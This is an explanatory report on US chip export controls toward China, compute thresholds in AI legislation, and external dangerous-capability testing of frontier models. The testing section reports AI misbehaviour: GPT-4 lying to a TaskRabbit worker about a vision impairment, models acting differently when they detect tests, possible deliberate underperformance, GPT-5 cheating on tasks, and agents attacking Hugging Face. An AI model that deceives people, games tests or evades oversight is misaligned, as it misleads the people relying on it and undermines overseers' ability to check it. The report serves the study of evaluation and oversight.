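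The controls also had a military rationale that did not depend on any theory about AI. In April 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that a Chinese military research centre was simulating hypersonic missiles on a supercomputer whose chips relied on American design software. Within days the Commerce Department restricted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations. According to Buchanan, when officials justified the 2022 rule, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before they mentioned very powerful AI. He believes the policy was sound on those grounds alone.

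McGuire told The Wire China that his colleagues had realised there was a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies names CSET and the National Security Commission as the two most influential institutions outside government on chip controls, and he belonged to neither. Most of the other evidence comes from the officials themselves. The Wire China and the Carnegie Endowment probably interviewed many of the same people, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

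The lag depends on which document counts as the start.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the rule of 7 October 2022 | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | March 2018 | 4 years 7 months | Export controls as one useful tool, without details |
| Matheny | January 2019 | 3 years 9 months | Control equipment but not AI chips |
| Flynn | February 2020 | 2 years 8 months | Control equipment first; chips not yet |
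| Buchanan in *Foreign Affairs* | Summer 2020 | A little over 2 years | Compete on computing power, not data |
| National Security Commission | March 2021 | 1 year 7 months | Export controls to keep a two-generation lead |

The best starting date for the equipment controls is that of Matheny's letter, which named the measure and went to the agency responsible. The rule followed three years and nine months later and became binding within weeks of its announcement. Medical findings usually take longer to reach official guidelines. The chip ban has no equally good starting date. Hwang was too vague to provide one, Matheny opposed the idea, and Flynn thought it premature. The closest to a full proposal may be the NSC's unpublished internal paper of 2021.

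This makes credit hard to assign. CSET's clearest public proposal was to control equipment. Those controls would probably have come anyway, since officials were already pressing the Dutch and Biden's team had ordered the work before its own experts started their jobs. The broad 2022 ban on chips looks much less inevitable. The Treasury and the Commerce Department had doubts about it, and Buchanan recalls that few people in government cared about AI at the time. So the former CSET researchers probably made the most difference to the chip ban, where the rule departed from CSET's early advice.

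A rough guess is that this group brought the ban forward by one to two years. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 forced every government to think about AI, so a similar ban might well have followed in 2023 or 2024 without the group's work. The first of those years counts for less than the second because Nvidia soon found a legal way to keep selling.

The case is still evidence against the view that ideas need professional advocates to become policy, since the most important paid lobbying was on Nvidia's side and it failed. But Chhabra spent much of his time in government getting the departments to agree, which is a kind of advocacy, and he could do it only because Sullivan and Biden backed him. Buchanan's remark that the theory was the easy part also fits Green-Lowe's view fairly well. The chip ban probably would not have happened when it did if CSET had published the same reports but none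 of its staff had gone into government.

### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The first version of the rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area. The density test stopped companies from getting around the limit by selling a larger number of smaller chips. The changes also ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China, although the Commerce Department had at first proposed letting Nvidia sell something equivalent to the A800. Buchanan says he would have liked to use the density measure in 2022.

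The next round, in December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and brought more foreign-made equipment under American jurisdiction, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Officials were also worried that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued what became known as the diffusion rule, a framework of more than 200 pages for controlling sales of AI chips worldwide. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and David Sacks, the new administration's AI adviser, said it had to be scrapped. The Commerce Department withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

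Nvidia had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to fit within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August the administration asked Nvidia for 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales in return. It was now treating export controls as something to trade in negotiations with Beijing, which was restricting sales of rare earth minerals.

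In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100, which the controls were originally meant to keep out of China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes a rule under which officials would consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to American customers and that the buyer screened its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Nvidia received its first licence in February 2026, for a small number of chips and subject to a 25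 per cent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

Approvals then grew quickly. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed them up. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the government had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). These approvals came within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon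 lists as Chinese military companies.

On the same day, a stricter rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, which the earlier controls did not prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant compute to firms headquartered in China. The government also restored licence requirements for a wider group of countries and, citing the risk that chips would be diverted, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. This partly restores what the diffusion rule was meant to do, about eighteen months after it was withdrawn. By the end of 2026, the United States had therefore made it harder for Chinese firms to rent its best chips abroad, while licensing direct sales of very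 good chips to them.

The reversals were easier because the policy depended on agency rules and a small number of people. Unlike the acts of Congress that Green-Lowe prefers, such rules can be withdrawn quickly if the president wants. The second Trump administration also closed the NSC directorate that had drawn up the controls, and the Commerce Department's export bureau lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on policy and licences.

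### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls changed what companies did. Nvidia stopped selling its best chips to China and redesigned its products twice. Its Chinese revenue still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 because demand for AI chips was rising fast, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. There is much more dispute about whether the controls held back Chinese AI.

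People who think the export controls worked point to the shortage of chips in China. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told Congress that China would be able to make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. In six months of 2026, more than four times that many American chips were approved for sale to China. The comparison is rough, since the chips differ in power and Chinese output may have grown, but it suggests how many chips the earlier restrictions had kept out of the country. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under Trump and Biden, called the supply of chips China's biggest constraint in the AI race.

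DeepSeek's V3 model, released at the end of 2024, is the usual evidence against the controls because it came close to the best American models of the time. Time magazine took it as a strong sign that smuggled chips were helping China to train cutting-edge models. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, the modified chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. If that is accurate, V3 is better evidence of a gap in the first version of the rule than of smuggling or a flaw in the idea of controlling chips.

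A more serious objection is that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), an opinion piece, argues this about Huawei. Nvidia has said much the same and has an obvious interest in doing so, but Matheny, who had no such interest, predicted the same outcome in 2019. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

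China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without the 2022 rule. It had been spending heavily on one for years, and the measures against Huawei and SMIC had already given its companies a reason to look for local suppliers. The 2022 rule surely added to the pressure, since a Chinese firm that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. Nobody has a good way to separate that effect from the rest. The controls could also have both left Chinese developers short of compute for several years and given them a stronger domestic supplier by the end. Buchanan's defence of the policy allows for this. He says a lead in computing power gives the United States time, and that the country gets no credit if it wastes that time.

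The reopening of the market by the United States in 2026 supports the critics. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing was now restricting imports. In August it let through the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, but most of the chips that each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside mainland China. A government desperate for chips would presumably have taken all it could get. Either Chinese chips had become good enough for most purposes, or Beijing was willing to accept worse ones so that Washington could not cut it off again.

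## Computing thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The United States set one at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the European Union agreed on 10^25 less than six weeks later. Both thresholds rely on compute being easier to measure than danger.

A developer can estimate the count before training starts. For most language models the usual formula is:

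C = 6ND

The computation needed to train a model is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

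Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one.

The other way to count operations is from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated the cost of training on the newer H100 at $2 an hour per chip. Allowing for bugs and failed runs, he got about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26.

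### Where the numbers came from

Researchers were measuring training compute long before anyone wanted to regulate it. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three or four months since 2012. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, later data covering more systems suggest a doubling time of about six months. Together with the scaling laws of 2020, this work gave people a reason to treat compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, but it offered no guidance on how to legislate.

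*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose lead author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, connected computing thresholds to law. It called for some rules to apply during development, so a regulator could not wait for a finished model and test it. An appendix lists several ways to decide in advance which models to cover. One is to treat any general-purpose model trained on more than, "for example", 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. The appendix states that it makes no definite recommendation. It also suggests exempting all models below 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small companies under that threshold could be sure the rules did not apply to them. That October, CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* called *Frontier AI Regulation* the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation.

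Jeff Alstott (2023) next proposed the number to Congress. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, he said the government should require strong security for very large models. He suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times more than any developer had yet used. He also wanted companies to report large computing clusters and independent assessors to examine frontier models, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones. Alstott worked at RAND, whose president by then was Jason Matheny, and had previously served on the NSC.

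Forty-one days later, Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the government about any planned training run above 10^26 operations. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things, and how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters). Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere.

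Some evidence connects the order to RAND. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter, Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the threshold. RAND did not deny having helped, but its spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to the order, which he presented as a scheme for censorship, and he exaggerated when he said it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted compulsory security and a way to stop unsafe releases, but, as Heim and Koessler point out, the order required companies only to report on their security and testing.

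No public document shows who chose 10^26. The match between the paper, the testimony and the order is only weak evidence of who chose it, because GPT-4 had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, and anyone looking for a power of ten just above every existing model would have picked 10^26. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary, which is a little harsh, though the number was certainly convenient. RAND's drafts could probably settle the question if anyone published them.

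The European threshold is less well documented. The EU settled it in December 2023 in the last trilogue, the closed negotiation between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report of a compromise text under which a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as posing "systemic risk".

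Accounts of how the 10^25 threshold entered the AI Act are hard to reconcile. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, complained that negotiators had tightened the compute threshold in the latest trilogue. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* says that previous drafts had already suggested 10^25. Both could be right if those drafts date from the final days of negotiations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Commission and Spain, which was chairing the member states' side, with guiding the deal on these models, but does not say who proposed the number. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research proposal, also recommends training compute as the first test, but it is undated, so it is unclear whether it preceded the Act's threshold.

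It is clearer what the European threshold was for than who chose it. The Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Heim and Koessler read 10^25 as a threshold meant to cover existing frontier models, while the American threshold covered only future ones. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) objected the day after the deal that the threshold was too high, since only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded it. Clark predicted the following March that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Clark was closer, as Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10^25 by mid-2025.

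### What the research supplied

*Frontier AI Regulation* preceded the American order by less than four months and the European deal by five. By contrast, the equipment controls on China came nearly four years after Matheny's letter. Green-Lowe places arguments about how many FLOP should trigger a duty three steps away from law, but here an argument in an appendix quickly became part of a presidential order. Counting from the 2018 measurements would make the lag almost five and a half years, but those measurements came with no policy proposal.

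Binding rules took longer to arrive in Europe. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, while the EU's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, just over two years after the paper.

Officials were already looking for a definition when the paper appeared. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies. These covered models more powerful overall than the current frontier, and the text listed GPT-4 and several others as examples of that frontier. The definition showed which models officials wanted to cover, but a company couldn't use it to tell in advance whether its next model would be covered, as it could with a compute threshold.

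The idea of defining the frontier by compute came from this research, and the US number probably did too, since 10^26 appeared in the paper and the testimony before the order. There is good reason to think Europe's idea came from the same discussion, but there is no evidence that any researcher proposed 10^25 before negotiators adopted it. Without this work, the US order would probably have come at about the same time, but with a vaguer definition.

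The American rule may also have changed little. Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) still reported no known example. Companies also had to report planned training runs, so the government may have learned something useful, but it did not publish what it received. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and at about the time the first models were exceeding the threshold.

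### The number in state law

By then, the threshold of 10^26 operations had spread to other rules and bills. The short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025 used it to decide which unpublished model weights needed an export licence. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, argued that this left out existing models that developers had already tested for very dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it judged models by their size and cost.

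Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but applies its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, with the same compute threshold and criteria based on the cost of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and legislators agreed to changes that included California's revenue threshold. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

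The argument for also setting a minimum training cost is that computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $7 million in 2031. A law with only a fixed compute threshold would gradually extend to universities and small companies, which the July 2023 paper's proposal was meant to exempt.

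A cost test prevents this, but the cost of a run can be disputed because it depends on what a company pays for its chips and whether it counts failed attempts. Companies already calculate their annual revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and escape the heavier duties. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California's working group on frontier AI to combine compute thresholds with exemptions, tiers of duties and capability tests. The state laws follow part of that advice.

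### A first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism of these thresholds in July 2024. She found no clear scientific support for using compute as a measure of risk and called existing thresholds shortsighted. Her opponents concede much of this. Heim and Koessler explain that compute predicts a model's error on its training task, which predicts its abilities, which in turn predict the risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute predicts risk only very loosely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions.

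Defenders of computing thresholds argue that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count and picks out a few models, and more expensive tests then determine which of those need safeguards. EU law similarly requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million users. The AI Act also lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

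This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers mainly lose some time and money, but much less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. The serious objections are all about the dangerous models that the threshold misses.

Efficiency is the most obvious problem, and *Frontier AI Regulation* raised it from the start, because the same FLOP produce more capability as algorithms improve. DeepSeek's V3, a near-frontier Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N as the 37 billion parameters in use, 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. (Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, but parameters not used for a given token add no computation.)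 So a year after negotiators chose the EU threshold to catch frontier models, a model very near the frontier fell well below it. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the compute count harder to interpret because the smaller model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to create. The AI Act's preamble says the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the RAISE bill of June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute used for distillation cost more than $5 million. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already described a related problem, in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and another trains it further.

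Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute, so a model trained on 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained on as much as 2 × 10^26. But they advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. That advice is now outdated, because since late 2024 leading developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. SB 53 sensibly counts training after the main run too.

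Counts of training operations leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. A model that spends longer working on a problem often does better, so its abilities depend partly on how much a user is willing to pay. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes using extra compute at run time as one of four ways around the existing laws, along with fine-tuning, reusing and expanding models. MIRI, a research institute that wants strict international limits on AI, also lists run-time compute among the main uncertainties in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, but still bases its proposed treaty on FLOP.

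Heim, Anderljung and colleagues have a partial reply. As long as more compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from the few developers who can afford the most compute, and a threshold that rises with the frontier will still cover those developers. This helps if the worry is about the newest and least understood models. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall over time, because that ability becomes cheaper to produce. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested lowering the number by a formula, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A single threshold can't both rise and fall, so the choice depends on which danger the law is meant to address. Some specialised models would fall below either kind of threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations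 to train.

Compute thresholds are also hard to enforce. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that a cloud company could check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. But Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that no method yet existed for verifying that somebody was training a large model. When a developer uses its own data centre, there is no cloud company to check its compute use, so regulators mostly have to trust what the developer reports.

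An executive order of June 2026 uses test results instead of compute as its trigger. It tells federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model" (text annotated by the think tank CNAS, 2026). The framework for developers is voluntary, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The tests would measure dangerous capabilities more directly than a FLOP count does, and they could catch an efficient model like V3. But they can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate 6ND before buying the chips.

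## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network or help somebody make a weapon. These more expensive tests are meant to follow when a model exceeds a compute threshold. In 2021 hardly any developer ran them. By late 2026 the leading developers ran them before most major releases, some governments also ran them, and two companies had agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

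### GPT-4 and the first outside test

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to set up ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which became the separate nonprofit METR in December 2023. Her team examined whether a model could operate without its developer by earning money, renting computers and copying itself onto them. This differed from the testing that software companies had long paid outsiders to do, which looked for weaknesses in their products.

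OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and reported the team's findings in the system card, a safety document it published when the model launched in March 2023. ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass work to copies of itself. The team then tested it on parts of the larger problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server.

GPT-4 could not combine the individual tasks, and the preliminary finding was that it was ineffective at replicating itself and gathering resources. Most people remember one task that it did complete. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. An experimenter helped along the way, so the episode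 is better evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie than that it could act alone.

The negative result was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because ARC Evals could not train the model further to bring out its abilities and tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

### The 2023 proposal

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned this practice into a general proposal. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and the Alignment Research Center. They argued that developers cannot predict everything a model will be able to do, because training can produce abilities that nobody sought. They wanted AI regulation to rely on tests of the model itself, as regulation of drugs and airliners relies on tests of the product. By extreme risks they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands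 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model could do if it or its user were trying to cause harm. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, manipulating people, building other AI systems and escaping from the developer's control. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting being shut down.

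"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a simple rule for combining tests of a model's capabilities with tests of its alignment. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or its own goals are bad. The developer therefore doesn't need to prove that a model has good goals if it can't do much damage. This helps because the paper predicts that alignment tests will be harder to build, since a model that behaves well in a few artificial situations may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to gain influence.

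Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test before, during and after training, and to delay training or release if the results were worrying enough. They also wanted outside auditors and, eventually, a regulator whose approval developers might need for risky training runs.

### How an evaluation works

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026 is a good example of the steps involved.

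The testers begin with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm and how. Here it was an attacker who uses an AI model to take over a company's computer network. The testers need this detail to decide what to measure. Nobody can list every possible threat in advance, so an AI model can pass all its tests and still be dangerous in a way the testers did not consider.

They then build a task that represents the threat. The institute used a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control.

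In the next step, elicitation, testers try to draw out the model's full ability. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Testers therefore give a model tools and plenty of computing time, try different instructions, and sometimes train it further. A model may refuse a task it can do, so developers may give testers a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside testers versions of GPT-5 with and without these safeguards to assess cyber and biological risks.

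A score also has to be compared with a baseline. The institute estimated that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the simulated attack, and it compared the model with earlier ones. For biological weapons, the useful comparison is usually between a novice who has the model and a novice who has only the internet. Running that trial takes a lot of time, so OpenAI has also asked specialists to try a model and judge how much its advice would help a novice. This is faster, but it depends on the specialists' opinion of what a novice would find difficult.

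Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

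Ten attempts are also rather few. A result of 3 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. And an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 97 per cent chance in ten. Small samples are a bigger problem when the model fails every time. After n failures in n attempts, the highest plausible success rate is roughly 3/n, so a model that has failed all 30 attempts might still succeed one time in ten.

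The last step is to decide about training, release or safeguards. Anthropic chose to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely because of the hacking abilities it found in its own tests. The British results supported that decision, which Anthropic had already made.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

These tests quickly become outdated. In December 2024 the US and UK institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The US institute gave it 40 problems from public hacking competitions, and o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. Sixteen months later, British testers needed a simulated network to find the limits of a new model.

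If a model fails an easy test despite serious effort, testers can be fairly confident that it can't do the harder thing they are worried about. They learn much less if it passes, because real attacks are more difficult than exercises. Capability tests therefore worked best when models were weak. Once models pass most of them, a developer has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not misbehave, and the evidence for either is less direct.

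Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that this might lead a model to behave well during an evaluation. The problem weakens alignment tests most, since good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Capability tests are less affected, because a model would have to do badly on purpose to hide a capability.

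Testers now also check whether models deliberately underperform. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote while working on its tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately, though the review found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. An outsider with access only to the finished model could not have done either check, so the quality of outside testing depends heavily on what the company is willing to share.

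### From company practice to law

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included having both staff and outsiders test new models for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks. They also agreed to consider whether a model could copy itself.

The item on self-copying is the best evidence that the research influenced the commitments. Any national security official might have thought of weapons and hacking, but self-copying was the speciality of a small nonprofit that had published its first results four months earlier. However, officials negotiated the text with the companies, several of which employed people who had co-written the May paper, so the idea may have reached the White House through the companies. The companies were also promising something they had already begun to do.

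The lag was about two months, counting from the May paper. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who both helped write it, had argued in 2021 that governments should learn to measure and monitor AI systems. The lag would be two years if counted from that proposal, but the proposal was general and did not set out tests for extreme risks.

The commitments were unenforceable and did not specify what result should stop a release, but they gave governments a reason to ask for access. Britain and the United States soon had institutes that could use that access, and Jade Leung and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the paper, took senior technical posts at them. By 2025 outside testing had become fairly routine. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and with three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors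 received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model as well as the candidates for release.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document what they did. This requirement took effect in August 2025, a little over two years after the paper came out. The Act lets companies do the testing themselves, so it covers only part of what the paper recommended. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing whether developers could lose control of their models.

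### What outside evaluators may see and publish

At first, companies gave testers access voluntarily and could limit it. In 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage risk by itself. Contracts also restricted what testers could publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to submit publications for its written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

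Money is another possible source of pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it never makes payment depend on the result. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its independence is therefore better protected than a paid contractor's, though a company could still make its work much harder by withdrawing access.

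Even generous access to a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers, because companies use new models internally long before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

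That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

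In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't send them away.

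OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these as a pilot. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

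The terms vary a good deal. Those below for Anthropic come from METR and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
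|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Question | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
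| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that nobody can confirm | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

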